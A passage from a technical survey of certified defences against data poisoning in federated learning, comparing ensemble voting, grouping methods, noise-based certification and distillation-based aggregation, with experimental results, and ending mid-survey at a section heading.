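$$m^* = \left\lfloor \frac{n_y - n_z - \mathbb{1}_{z<y}}{2} \right\rfloor ,$$

where $\mathbb{1}_{z<y}$ is 1 if the runner-up comes first in that order and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down.

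Suppose 350 of 500 models classify a digit as a 3 and 150 classify it as an 8. The level is 100, because 100 malicious clients can at most force a tie at 250, which the 3 wins. If instead 350 models vote for the 8 and 150 for the 3, the level is 99, because the 3 would win the tie.

The level is again higher when the other votes are scattered. If none of the other nine digits gets more than 17 of the remaining 150 votes, 350 votes are enough to withstand 166 malicious clients. The random-subset algorithm lacks this advantage.

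DPA's certificate uses the same formula but counts changes to the dataset. Altering an example counts as two changes, a removal and an insertion, because the altered example may land in a different part and affect a second model. A malicious client counts only once, since its ID stays the same.

### The ceiling at equal cost

Even a unanimous vote of $N$ models can withstand only about $N/2$ malicious clients. With 500 models and 1,000 clients, the limit is 250, or a quarter of the clients. Random groups of two clients, which require the same amount of training on average, have a limit of 292 if the server trains a model on every possible pair. This limit is higher because two attackers sometimes share a pair, whereas the certificate for disjoint groups must cover the case where every attacker is in a different group.

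With only 500 random pairs, the server has to estimate the vote, and the ceiling falls to 270. The table shows how many of the 500 models must vote for the winning label, assuming that the runner-up gets all the other votes and loses ties. The figures for the random pairs use the same error probability as before, 0.001 across 10,000 test inputs.

| Malicious clients | Disjoint groups | Random pairs |
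|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 | 309 |
| 100 | 350 | 398 |
| 200 | 450 | 468 |
| 250 | 500 | 494 |
| 270 | impossible | 500 |

Disjoint groups need fewer votes than random subsets, except when the number of malicious clients is near the maximum that disjoint groups can tolerate. That maximum is about ten for the 20 models on CIFAR-10 and seven for the 15 models on activity recognition. Disjoint groups also work with numbers of models that were too small for random subsets.

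The ceiling depends on the number of groups, so adding clients to the same groups does not raise it. In one experiment, 80,000 Reddit users trained 500 models that predict the next word of a post. The ceiling was again 250 clients, which was only 0.3% of the federation. To withstand attacks by 1% of these users, the server would need at least 1,600 groups of about 50 users each.

### Certified accuracy and measured attacks

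The best-known result in *FLCert* comes from the MNIST digits, with 1,000 clients in 500 groups and plain averaging within each group. When the clients' data were evenly mixed, certified accuracy was 81% with 100 malicious clients. For each digit in that 81%, the correct label led by at least 200 votes, although each model had learned from only about 120 images on average. On a less even split of the data, certified accuracy was about 74%.

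Repeating the experiment with 50 different pairs of random seeds, one for the hash function and one for training, changed the results little. Without malicious clients, a single FedAvg model was more accurate than the ensemble on all five datasets.

Cao and colleagues also attacked the models. They used 200 groups on MNIST because Krum, the median and the trimmed mean are not defined for groups of two. A single model generally did as well as the ensemble or better when few clients were malicious, and the ensemble did better when many were. With FLTrust, both withstood the attacks.

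With plain averaging, the untargeted attack in this test only stopped a group's model from learning. A more dangerous attacker would make all the models it reaches vote for the same wrong label. The certificate covers that attacker too, so certified accuracy is a safer guide than these test results.

### Why the groups cannot be very small

Levine and Feizi's results for DPA show the same trade-off between robustness and the amount of data used to train each model. The last column gives how many training examples can be inserted or removed with at least half of the test images still classified correctly.

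| Dataset | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |

With 3,000 models on MNIST, each model learns from about 20 images and is wrong half the time. The vote is still right 93% of the time because the errors are spread over nine wrong digits. On CIFAR-10, a harder task, dividing the clients among more models makes each model so weak that both accuracy and robustness fall.

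Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose that every defence faces a limit of this kind. Suppose the most data-efficient learning method needs $q$ clean examples to classify a given input reliably. The conjecture is that, for a training set of $S$ examples, an attacker who knows the distribution of the clean data can make any method do no better than guessing on that input by inserting and removing on the order of $S/q$ examples.

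Intuitively, if one in every $q$ examples is poisoned, a sample of $q$ examples will typically contain a poisoned one. The supporting theory compares two possible data distributions that call for different answers. Let $\delta$ be their total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. An attacker can make data from one distribution look like data from the other by changing a share $\delta$ of the examples. A learner needs at least about $1/\delta$ clean examples to tell the two apart, so it needs more examples when an attacker can succeed by changing a smaller share.

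Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture for three simple kinds of problem but not in general. In one, the data form $k$ perfectly separated clusters, and the learner only has to find each cluster's label. This takes on the order of $k$ examples, and no defence works once about one example in $k$ is poisoned.

The server can split $S$ examples into $S/q$ groups of $q$, each just large enough to train a usable model, and the vote then withstands a number of poisoned examples proportional to $S/q$. If the conjecture is true, no other defence can improve on this number by more than a constant factor. That constant could be large, however, and the argument requires the server to use the most data-efficient learning method, which is usually unknown.

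The conjecture is about examples, but similar arithmetic applies to clients. Suppose 1,000 clients have 60 images each. If training a usable model takes 120 images, each group needs two clients, and the vote among the resulting 500 groups can withstand at most 250 malicious clients. If it takes 3,000 images, each group needs 50 clients, which leaves 20 groups and lowers the limit to about ten malicious clients. The groups could be smaller if each client had more data, which is consistent with Konstantinov and colleagues' finding that data per source matters more than the number of sources.

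A server can therefore improve the defence by using a training method that needs less data. Wang and colleagues did this with data augmentation, which trains a model on altered copies of its images. On CIFAR-10, this roughly halved the data needed for the same accuracy, so the server could use twice as many groups. DPA could then withstand roughly twice as many poisoned examples at similar certified accuracy, and more than three times as many on a set of German traffic signs.

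In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) also found evidence on a much larger image collection that $S/q$ is a practical estimate of how many models a server can use without losing accuracy.

The limit applies to one input at a time. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that the conjecture may overestimate how much attacks can reduce overall accuracy, because changing the answers to different inputs may require different poisoned examples. An attacker who can defeat the defence on any single image may be unable to defeat it on all images at once.

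### Training and running many models

A client's work depends on how many training rounds it takes part in. If a single model trains for $T$ rounds and the server picks a share $\beta$ of the clients for each round, a client takes part in $\beta T$ rounds on average. With disjoint groups, it takes part in $\beta_e T_e$ rounds on average, where $\beta_e$ is the share of its group picked for each round and $T_e$ is the number of rounds the group's model trains for.

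In Cao and colleagues' example, the single model trains for 1,000 rounds with a tenth of the clients in each, so a client takes part in 100 rounds. Each client also takes part in 100 rounds if its group trains for that long with all its members. On the unevenly split digits, this training gave a certified accuracy of 73% with 100 malicious clients, compared with 74% after longer training.

Wang and Feizi reduce the computation needed to run all $N$ models at prediction time by making each model smaller, since each has less data to learn from. They divide each layer's width by $\sqrt{N}$. Computation grows roughly with the square of the width, so the $N$ models together should need about as much as one full-sized network.

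On 1.28 million small images from 1,000 classes, training a single network took 5.3 hours and training 16 narrower ones took 2.9 hours in total. But classifying 50,000 images took 78 seconds with the 16 networks and 14 seconds with the single one. Very narrow networks save less computation than the rule predicts because the computation in some parts, such as the final layer, grows only in proportion to the width. Federated clients would also send smaller updates if they trained narrower models.

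### One model with added noise

*CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) certifies predictions while training only one model. In every round, the server averages the updates, scales down the resulting parameters if their norm exceeds a set limit, and adds random noise. After training, it makes many noisy copies of the final model and takes a vote among their predictions. This vote is meant to make the prediction insensitive to small changes in the parameters. It does not work by outvoting malicious clients, since all the copies come from the same model.

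CRFL's certificate covers an attack in which malicious clients plant a backdoor in their data, scale up their updates, and send them only once, all in the same round. The prediction provably stays the same if the change to their data is small enough. Xie and colleagues argue that ensembles require hundreds of models and certify only against whole malicious clients, whereas CRFL can also certify against changes to individual examples or features.

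Cao and colleagues compared the two methods and found that CRFL's certified accuracy fell to zero with one malicious client, because their definition lets such a client change its data without limit and attack in any round. Xie and colleagues never claimed that CRFL covers this case, so the zero reflects a narrower guarantee rather than a measured failure. However, the broader guarantee is the relevant one for a server that cannot check its clients. Without attackers, CRFL was more accurate than the ensemble.

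*On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) tested CRFL against the F3BA backdoor attack. Adding enough noise stopped the attack but greatly reduced accuracy.

### What the count of malicious clients leaves out

Fake clients also threaten disjoint groups, and Cao and colleagues note that one powerful computer can simulate many smartphones. If the hash assigns fake clients to 500 groups at random, an attacker needs about 346 registrations on average to reach 250 of the groups. *Fake or Compromised?* estimates that a fake client costs about a dollar, so these registrations would cost less than $350. The cost would be the same in a federation with 80,000 honest clients, where the fake ones would make up only 0.4% of the total.

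In such a large federation, a robust aggregation rule within the groups could help, because one fake client would be outnumbered by about 160 honest ones. The certificate does not account for this, so the server would have to use more groups to raise the certified number.

The guarantee does not cover a dishonest server, because the proof assumes that the server keeps the groups separate and counts the votes correctly. A server could corrupt the result without any malicious clients by training every group's model with the same poisoned data or by reporting a different winner. Clients could count the votes themselves if they received all the models, but this would not show whether the server had tampered with the training.

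Training must also be repeatable, and fixed random seeds alone do not ensure this. Phones lose their connection, so the same group may train differently on another day. The certificate still makes sense if these interruptions would have been the same without the attack, but not if attackers can cause them, for example by overloading the server.

#### Shared pretrained models

Groups that start from the same pretrained model need much less data, which should allow many more groups. In a variant of DPA, Levine and Feizi first trained a shared feature extractor, a network that turns images into useful summaries, on all the images without their labels. Each voting model then learned from the labels in its own part of the data. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, the ensemble reached 89.0% accuracy, compared with 44.5% for ordinary DPA, and its predictions for at least half of the test images could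 withstand 392 changed labels.

This variant protects only against changed labels, because altered images could affect the shared extractor and therefore every vote. A pretrained model downloaded from the internet creates the same problem for groups of clients. If it contains a backdoor that survives further training, all 500 models may give the attacker's answer on images with the trigger. The server would then certify this answer as robust to about 250 malicious clients, even though no client is malicious.

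#### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation is less of an obstacle to voting than to robust rules, because the certificate allows plain averaging within each group.

However, small groups undermine the privacy that secure aggregation provides. If 1,000 clients are hashed into 500 groups, about 135 will be alone in their group, and the server will receive each one's individual update. In a group of two equally weighted clients, each can work out the other's update from the new model and its own update. Larger groups protect privacy better, but the vote can then withstand fewer malicious clients.

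### Voting on actions

The same grouping works when models choose actions instead of labels. In reinforcement learning, an agent such as a robot uses the rewards it receives to learn a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each state of its environment. In the federated version, agents keep their experience private and send the server their updates to a shared policy.

Fang, Wang and Gong (2025), in *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning*, divide the agents into $K$ groups by hashing their IDs, and each group trains its own policy. After training, all $K$ policies propose an action for the current state. If there is a fixed set of actions, such as "left" and "right", the system takes the majority choice, and the certificate is the same as for labels.

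Some actions are continuous, such as how hard to push a cart. For these, Fang and colleagues take the geometric median of the proposals. If $m$ agents are malicious and $m < K/2$, the attack moves the chosen action by at most

$$\frac{2w(K-m)}{K-2m},$$

where $w$ is the largest distance between the ensemble's action without an attack and any single policy's proposal. With five policies, the limit is about $2.7w$ for one malicious agent and $6w$ for two. The guarantee is therefore strong only when the honest policies nearly agree. Fang and colleagues also tried combining the continuous actions with the plain average or the trimmed mean, but attacks got through both.

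They tested the ensemble on three standard control tasks with 30 agents, nine of them malicious, split into five groups. One of the attacks was their own Normalized attack, which tries to turn the combined update as far as possible from its honest direction. The table shows the rewards for two combinations of task, rule and attack. FedPG-BR is a robust rule designed for federated reinforcement learning.

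| Task | Rule | Attack | One policy for all agents | Five policies voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | FedPG-BR | Normalized | 101.4 | 500 |
| Inverted pendulum | Trimmed mean | Random actions | 152.7 | 1,000 |

The ensembles matched the rewards of training without an attack. They also remained robust on the cart task when 40% of the agents were malicious.

The theorem does not explain these results, because five policies can withstand at most two malicious agents, not nine. If each group has six agents, the chance that three or more of the five groups contain no malicious agent is about one in 6,500. Most policies must therefore have come from groups with malicious agents, and the robust rules within the groups must have provided much of the protection. Ensembles that used plain averaging within the groups remained vulnerable, which is consistent with this explanation.

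It is less clear why a robust rule that fails with nine attackers among 30 agents should succeed in smaller groups with the same average share of attackers. One possible reason is that some groups have few attackers by chance, and the policies trained in those groups outvote the rest. The attacks were also designed to disturb the combined update, not to make several policies choose the same wrong action, so an attack aimed at the vote might do more damage.

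The certificate also covers only one decision at a time, while an agent makes many in a row. If every action is certified, a malicious agent cannot change what happens. But one changed action can lead to a state that would never have occurred otherwise, and certificates computed for the original states do not apply there. With continuous actions, even small permitted deviations can add up over successive steps.

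## How voting fares when clients hold different kinds of data

The guarantees for voting hold no matter how the data are spread among the clients, but they protect against fewer malicious clients when the vote margin is smaller. If honest groups disagree because their clients hold different data, the margin is small even without an attacker, and a few malicious clients can change the result.

### Groups with no examples of a class

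A model that has never seen a class will almost never vote for it, and instead gives whichever of its own labels fits best.

Suppose 50 clients hold images of handwritten digits. Ten have only 0s and 1s, ten have only 2s and 3s, and so on up to 8s and 9s. Nakada and colleagues call such data class-disjoint and call a set of clients with the same classes a distribution type. The server forms ten groups of five clients, and each group trains a model. The models then vote on a picture of a 3. As in FLCert-D, the lower label wins a tie.

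| How the server forms the groups | Groups with any 3s | Possible vote | Malicious clients withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| One client of each type per group | 10 | 10 for "3" | 4 |
| At random, typical draw | 7 | 7 for "3", 3 for "8" | 2 |
| At random, unlucky draw | 5 | 5 for "3", 5 for "8" | 0 |
| Clients of the same type together | 2 | 2 each for "0", "3", "5", "7" and "8" | none, the answer is already wrong |

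A random group of five has a 31% chance of having no 3s, so three of the ten models typically cannot give the right answer. In about 6% of draws, at least half of the groups have no 3s. All the clients in these examples are honest.

Grouping similar clients together ruins the vote. A model trained only on 2s and 3s may separate those two perfectly, but no model in the ensemble learns to tell a 3 from an 8. Such grouping does make the clients' updates agree during training, which would help robust averaging because its unavoidable error grows with the differences between honest clients.

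### Building groups that resemble the whole population

CARVY-FL, the method of Nakada and colleagues, does the opposite and spreads similar clients over different groups, which is known as anticlustering. It works in four steps:

1. Every client trains the same initial model on its own data for one epoch (a single pass through the data) and sends its update to the server.
2. The server compresses each update to 20 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the updates vary most. It then sorts the clients into clusters with X-means, an algorithm that also chooses the number of clusters.
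3. The server shuffles each cluster and forms a group by taking one client from every cluster. It repeats this until all the clusters are empty, skipping any that run out early.
4. Each group trains its own model, and the models vote. For training, the groups use SCAFFOLD, a variant of federated averaging that corrects clients' updates for the bias of their own data.

With five clusters of 20 clients, this produces 20 groups of five, and every group has examples of all ten digits.

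The number of groups equals the size of the largest cluster, which could cause problems when some types are rare. Suppose one type has 60 clients and four others have ten each. The algorithm forms 60 groups, 50 of which contain only a single client of the common type. If only one rare type holds a particular digit, just ten of the 60 models are trained on any examples of it. The server would do better with ten larger groups, but the vote could then withstand at most five malicious clients. Nakada and colleagues tested only types with equal numbers of clients.

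Anticlustering also makes robust rules hard to use within groups, since Krum or the median may discard the update from the only client in a group that has 3s. *OmniMed-FL* (2026), a study of federated learning for clinical diagnosis, warns of the same problem under severe label skew, though it tested no attackers. SCAFFOLD takes a plain average, so a single malicious client can control its group's model.

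### What the server learns and what clients can fake

The server needs each client's first update individually to form the groups, so the clients cannot use secure aggregation in that round. The server never receives any data or labels, but it can probably work out from the update which classes a client holds, and not just which clients are alike. For example, training only on 2s and 3s makes a network more likely to give those two answers and less likely to give the others. If the client is a hospital, this could reveal which diseases it treats.

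Nakada and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious client can manipulate its first update to influence which cluster it joins. If several malicious clients imitate the same type, they will end up in different groups, because the algorithm never puts two clients from one cluster in the same group. The certificate already assumes that every malicious client is in a different group, so it covers this case.

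The certificate does not account for attackers who change the groups of honest clients. Cao and colleagues' FLCert-D prevents this with fixed user IDs, but CARVY-FL has no such safeguard. Suppose that one of the 20 clients with 0s and 1s pretends to have 2s and 3s. The clusters then have 19, 21, 20, 20 and 20 members, and the server forms 21 groups instead of 20. Shuffling the altered clusters may also move many honest clients to other groups, so one malicious client can change more than one model.

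CARVY-FL's certified accuracy therefore holds only if malicious clients behave honestly until the server has formed the groups. A single impostor would probably do little damage, because most groups would still contain every type. Many fake clients could do more by joining the same cluster, because once it is larger than the others, each extra member adds a group with only one client. The server could restore the guarantee if it grouped clients by something they cannot change, such as a hospital's registered specialty.

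### Certified accuracy with class-disjoint clients

Nakada and colleagues tested CARVY-FL on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They divided 100 clients into five types of 20, and each type had data from two of the ten classes. They compared CARVY-FL's anticlustering with FLCert-D's random groups and with clustering, for which they gave the server the clients' true types. All three methods trained with SCAFFOLD, and the two baselines used 20 groups, as CARVY-FL normally did.

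With 50 training images per client on MNIST and no malicious clients, accuracy was 90.2% for anticlustering, 89.7% for random groups and 26.7% for clustering. The next table shows the largest number of malicious clients at which certified accuracy stayed above a given level.

| Certified accuracy above | Anticlustering | Random groups |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 | 2 |
| 60% | 9 | 3 |
| 40% | 9 | 4 |
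| 20% | 9 | 5 |

Random grouping hardly lowers accuracy when there are no attackers, but it narrows the margin between correct and wrong votes. Measuring only ordinary accuracy would not reveal this. With random groups, six or seven of the 20 models typically have no examples of a given digit, which leaves 13 or 14 correct votes. If the other models all vote for the same wrong digit, the vote can withstand about three malicious clients, and it can withstand a few more if their votes are split. The experiment found roughly the same.

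With 20 groups, voting can be certified against at most nine malicious clients for most digits and ten for a 0, and anticlustering comes close to this limit. To be certified against nine, a digit needs the votes of all 20 models, or in some cases 19. More than 60% of the test digits met this condition, although each model had learned from only about 250 images.

The poor result for clustering is probably due to ties. Only four of the 20 models can recognize any given digit, and four models can answer only 0 or 1. If those four agree on an image of another digit, they at least tie with the correct label, and ties go to the lower label. An ensemble that always answered 0 or 1 would be right on at most a fifth of the images, not far below the measured 26.7%.

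Results for random groups also depended heavily on the draw. With four malicious clients, the standard deviation of certified accuracy over ten trials was around ten percentage points for random groups and at most about one for anticlustering. Cao and colleagues had found little variation between draws, but they used 500 groups and only moderately uneven data.

On Fashion-MNIST, anticlustering again withstood up to about twice as many malicious clients at comparable certified accuracy. But with 50 or 500 images per client, X-means merged different types in one of the ten trials, and the server formed 25 groups instead of 20. These failures raised the standard deviation to as much as 15 points, which was higher than with random groups. In the failed trial with 500 images, certified accuracy was still higher than with random groups.

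### The number of groups

Nakada and colleagues also varied the number of groups. They summarised each result by the area under the curve that plots certified accuracy against the number of malicious clients, so a higher score means that more accuracy survives more attackers. These are the scores for MNIST with 500 images per client:

| Groups | Anticlustering | Random groups | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
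| 5 | 230 | 221 | 10 |
| 10 | 419 | 335 | 11 |
| 20 | 853 | 413 | 12 |
| 25 | 706 | 372 | 13 |
| 50 | 220 | 245 | 15 |
| 80 | 28 | 95 | 24 |

Anticlustering works best with 20 groups, the most that can each contain all five types of client. With 50 groups of two clients, each group covers only four digits, and anticlustering does worse than random grouping. If the same 100 clients had ten types instead of five, at most ten groups could contain every type. More variety among the clients therefore lowers the number of attackers the vote can withstand.

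### A backdoor attack on the groups

In the attack test, malicious clients gave the label 0 to images with a small square in the corner and enlarged their updates to dominate their group's average. With one to three such clients, the backdoor worked nearly every time against a single shared model.

With six malicious clients, anticlustering lowered the attack's average success by about 15% on MNIST and 10% on Fashion-MNIST, compared with random grouping. With eight, the reductions were about 50% and 40%, but with ten or eleven, anticlustering sometimes did worse than random grouping. Under anticlustering, Nakada and colleagues placed each attacker in a different group, so ten attackers controlled half the votes, and ties went to label 0, the attackers' target. Under random grouping, ten attackers reached only 8.7 groups on average, because some shared a group. None of the attackers tried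 to distort the grouping.

### When the skew is less extreme

Voting on MNIST works much better when clients have at least a few examples of every class. In their study of random subsets, Cao and colleagues divided 1,000 clients into ten sets and sent a share $q$ of each digit's images to one set, dividing the rest among the other nine. At $q = 0.1$, the data were evenly mixed. At $q = 0.9$, a tenth of the clients held 90% of the 3s, but certified accuracy was 83% with ten malicious clients.

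About 35% of the groups of ten had no client from the set with most of the 3s, so roughly 327 of the 500 models were trained with one. Certifying a prediction against ten malicious clients takes 355 votes, so some of the other models must also have recognised 3s. Their groups held about seven 3s on average among some 600 images, whereas with class-disjoint clients, a group that lacks one type of client has no images of that type's classes.

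A few examples can be enough because MNIST is an easy dataset, with centred digits of similar size on a plain background. Levine and Feizi's models needed far fewer images on MNIST than on CIFAR-10 to reach the same accuracy. The 83% figure also assumes that only 1% of clients are malicious. It is good evidence that voting can tolerate uneven amounts of each class on a simple task, but little evidence that it can handle missing classes or harder images.

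### One model per client

*Federated Inference* (Seo, Catak and colleagues, 2026) studies organisations that each train their own model and combine only the predictions. Each client is therefore its own group, so no grouping method can fill the gaps in its data.

In one experiment, Seo and colleagues had five clients train LeNet, a small image classifier, on different parts of CIFAR-10. They divided each class among the clients with a Dirichlet distribution. At α = 0.05, one client usually has most of the images of a class. They tested hard voting, in which each model casts one vote, and soft voting, which averages the models' probabilities for each label. The table shows mean accuracy over three runs.

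| α | Average single model | Best single model | Hard voting | Soft voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 23.7% | 40.5% | 29.7% | 28.6% |
| 0.1 | 28.5% | 41.7% | 40.6% | 42.5% |
| 0.3 | 36.5% | 41.5% | 48.9% | 57.3% |
| 0.5 | 41.4% | 50.3% | 54.0% | 60.3% |
| 1,000 (nearly IID) | 56.0% | 58.0% | 60.7% | 61.8% |

With the most skewed data, soft voting was almost 12 points worse than the best single model. This gap is only a rough estimate, because soft voting's results had a standard deviation of 13.4 points across three runs. A server would need labelled test data to identify the best model, and soft voting still did better than picking one at random.

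Moderate skew reduced soft voting's accuracy only slightly, even on CIFAR-10. As the data went from nearly IID to α = 0.5, the average single model lost about 15 points of accuracy, hard voting lost nearly seven, and soft voting lost less than two. The certificates for classification are based on hard vote counts, so they cannot use the confidence scores that make soft voting more accurate here.

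### Giving some votes more weight

Seo and colleagues also tried three ways of weighting the models' probabilities without using any labels:

- Entropy weighting gives more weight to confident models. A model's weight is proportional to $e^{-H}$, where the entropy $H$ is zero when the model puts all its probability on one label and largest when it spreads it equally.
- Spectral weighting looks at how the models' confidence rises and falls together over many unlabelled images, and favours models that follow the common pattern. It needs a large batch of images, so it cannot set weights from a single query.
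- Augmentation weighting rotates the image slightly and favours models whose outputs change more. The idea is that a model can be stable and confidently wrong on a class missing from its training data.

The next table shows accuracy at α = 0.05. The CIFAR-10 row comes from the LeNet experiment with five clients. The other rows come from experiments with three clients and ResNet-18, a larger network.

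| Dataset | Best single model | Hard voting | Soft voting | Entropy | Spectral | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 40.5% | 29.7% | 28.6% | 26.3% | 45.3% | 37.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 31.7% | 28.8% | 49.5% | 51.0% | 45.8% | 34.2% |
| Handwritten characters | 45.1% | 48.0% | 71.5% | 74.9% | 48.0% | 56.5% |
| Clothing | 56.6% | 44.7% | 57.3% | 58.6% | 66.3% | 63.3% |
| Colon tissue | 55.5% | 50.0% | 61.9% | 65.5% | 41.1% | 61.0% |
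| CT scans | 54.1% | 55.6% | 70.8% | 75.1% | 54.0% | 64.9% |

Soft voting beat the best single model on five of the six datasets, failing only on CIFAR-10. Hard voting lost to the best single model on four of the six. Entropy weighting improved on soft voting by one to four points on every dataset except CIFAR-10, where it did slightly worse. Spectral weighting gave the best results on CIFAR-10 and the clothing images, but it is unreliable. On the clothing images at α = 0.1, it reached only 50.4%, compared with 72.1% for soft voting.

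Seo and colleagues assume that nobody manipulates a model, and their weights would be risky otherwise. With ten classes, entropy weighting gives a completely certain model ten times the weight of a completely unsure one. If four honest models are completely unsure and a malicious fifth outputs a completely certain prediction, the malicious model gets 71% of the total weight, compared with 20% in an equal vote. Augmentation weighting has no upper limit on this ratio, so a malicious model could get almost all the weight if its outputs changed wildly when the image was rotated.

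## Distilling clients' predictions into one model

The voting schemes described so far have to keep all their models and run each one on every new input. Federated distillation uses the ensemble only during training. The clients' models label a shared public dataset, a single model learns from the combined labels, and only that model goes into use. In its simplest form, a round has four steps:

1. Each client trains a model on its private data.
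2. The client runs this model on the public dataset, which needs no labels, and sends the server its predictions. A prediction is a list of probabilities, one per class, such as 0.7 for "cat", 0.2 for "dog" and 0.1 for "fox".
3. The server combines the clients' predictions into one label per example, for instance by averaging them.
4. The server trains its own model, the student, to reproduce these labels. The clients start the next round from the student.

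### Robust to differences between clients

*Ensemble Distillation for Robust Model Fusion in Federated Learning* (Lin, Kong and colleagues, 2020) uses distillation to merge models that plain averaging merges badly or cannot merge. "Robust" in the title means tolerant of clients with different data and network designs, not resistant to attackers.

In FedDF, clients send whole models to the server. The server averages the parameters of models with the same structure, then trains the result on unlabelled images to match the average output of all the clients' models. On CIFAR-10 with very uneven data (α = 0.1), FedDF reached 75% accuracy after 39 rounds, while FedAvg needed 325.

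Lin and colleagues left security methods out of their comparisons and mentioned Krum only in a footnote, as a possible addition. They still needed to filter out failed models from honest clients. With one type of network, some clients' models did no better than random guessing, and FedAvg ended at 7.5% accuracy. When the server first used labelled validation images to find and drop these models, accuracy rose to 78.3%. A malicious client could get past this filter with a model that does well on ordinary images.

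Such a client could attack FedDF by shifting the averaged parameters from which the student starts. It could also dominate the labels, because FedDF averages logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities, and logits have no upper limit. If nine honest models score "cat" 5 points above "dog" and a malicious one scores "dog" 100 points above "cat", "dog" leads by 5.5 points on average. If the server averaged probabilities instead, "cat" would win with an average probability of 89%.

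### Ten numbers instead of 218,000

In *Cronus*, Chang, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2019) had already proposed sharing predictions as a defence against attackers. They mainly argue that robust averaging works better on predictions than on parameters, because a prediction has far fewer entries in which small errors can add up.

The network for the ten MNIST digits has layers of 784, 256, 64 and 10 units, and 218,058 parameters. Its prediction for an image has ten entries. The error limit for the coordinate-wise median depends on the square root of the dimension, which is about 467 for the parameters and 3.2 for the prediction.

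Cronus replaces the median with a filter that discards outliers along the direction of greatest spread, as RandEigen does. The server filters the clients' predictions for each public example separately. With this filter, the limit on the error does not grow with the dimension, but the number of clients required does. Chang and colleagues calculate that, on each of their four tasks, filtering parameters would require at least 120,000 times as many clients as filtering predictions.

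These figures overstate the gain for small federations, because the number of clients also limits the error. The MNIST test had at most 55 clients, which reduces the factor of 467 to about seven. An attacker can still spread small errors over 100,000 numbers, because each client sends ten numbers for each of 10,000 public images. But the server filters each image separately, and a small error in a label seldom changes which class is most likely.

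Chang and colleagues add that honest models differ less in their predictions than in their parameters, which makes false predictions easier to detect. Each Cronus client also keeps its own model instead of sharing a student, and trains it on both its private data and the newly labelled public data. The server therefore never overwrites a client's parameters.

They tested each method against the largest number of attackers it is supposed to withstand, and the plain average against one. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 16 honest clients.

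| Method | Malicious clients | No attack | Strongest attack tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1 | 88.4% | 11.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 15 | 89.1% | 15.1% |
| Krum | 13 | 84.5% | 18.0% |
| Bulyan | 4 | 89.0% | 75.6% |
| Cronus | 15 | 80.1% | 78.0% |

Cronus lost little accuracy under attack, even when almost half the clients were malicious. Without an attack, its accuracy was eight points lower than the plain average's, but still well above the 66.8% that clients reached by training alone.

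Sharing predictions instead of parameters also revealed less about the clients' data. One attack guesses whether a given record was in a client's training data, and random guessing would be right 50% of the time. On shopping records, the attack was right 77.1% of the time with FedAvg's parameters and 54.6% with Cronus's predictions. But the server needs each client's individual predictions to filter them, so secure aggregation cannot hide them from the server.

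Yu, Zhu and Hu (2024), in *Logit Poisoning Attack in Distillation-based Federated Learning and its Countermeasures*, object that researchers had tested Cronus and similar methods with attacks designed for model parameters. Their own attack shuffles the entries of a client's logits to destroy their information, then scales them up. *Logits Poisoning Attack in Federated Distillation* (2024) describes an attack that steers the student towards confident wrong answers, and *Peak-Controlled Logits Poisoning Attack in Federated Distillation* (2024) describes one that does more damage by choosing plausible wrong answers. Cronus's results in the table are therefore weaker evidence of its robustness than they appear to be.

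### Why probabilities limit an attacker

Roux, Zimmer and Pokutta (2024), in *On the Byzantine-Resilience of Distillation-Based Federated Learning*, study the basic four-step method, which they call FedDistill. Malicious clients can send any list of probabilities, but the entries cannot be negative and must add up to one. If a share α of the clients is malicious (again, not the Dirichlet parameter), the averaged label for a public example is

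$$\bar Y = (1-\alpha)\,\bar Y_{\mathcal H} + \alpha\,\bar Y_{\mathcal B},$$

where $\bar Y_{\mathcal H}$ is the honest clients' average prediction and $\bar Y_{\mathcal B}$ the malicious clients'. Two lists of probabilities are never more than $\sqrt2$ apart, so the attackers can move the label by at most $\sqrt2\,\alpha$. With one malicious client in ten, that is 0.14. A client that sends parameters can move their average as far as it likes.

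Even with this limit, attackers can change the result when the honest clients' predictions are uncertain. If the honest clients' average prediction puts "cat" ahead of "dog" by $L$, the attackers can reverse the order once their share of the clients exceeds $L/(1+L)$. They need about 44% of the clients to overturn a lead of 0.8, but only about 17% to overturn a lead of 0.2.

Malicious clients also act on the student only indirectly, through its training labels. Roux and colleagues prove that the false labels change the gradient of the student's loss $\mathcal L$ at parameters $w$ by a limited amount:

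$$\big\|\nabla_w \mathcal L(w, \bar Y_{\mathcal H}) - \nabla_w \mathcal L(w, \bar Y)\big\| \le C\alpha\,\big\|\bar Y_{\mathcal H} - \bar Y_{\mathcal B}\big\| \le \sqrt2\,C\alpha$$

The gradient of the loss on the honest labels is therefore at most $\sqrt2\,C\alpha$ once training on the false labels has converged. The proof gives no value for $C$, which depends on the student's parameters and the public data and could be large for a deep network. The bound also applies to the average loss on the public dataset, so it doesn't guarantee anything about the answer to any particular new input.

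The first experiment used CINIC-10, a larger dataset with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. FedAvg's accuracy collapsed when 10% of clients sent random noise. FedDistill's accuracy fell only from 80.2% to 76.9% when nine of 20 clients agreed on a random label for each image. The experiment compared two plain averages under two crude attacks, so it does not show that distillation beats robust averaging of updates.

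### Stronger attacks and a defence with a memory

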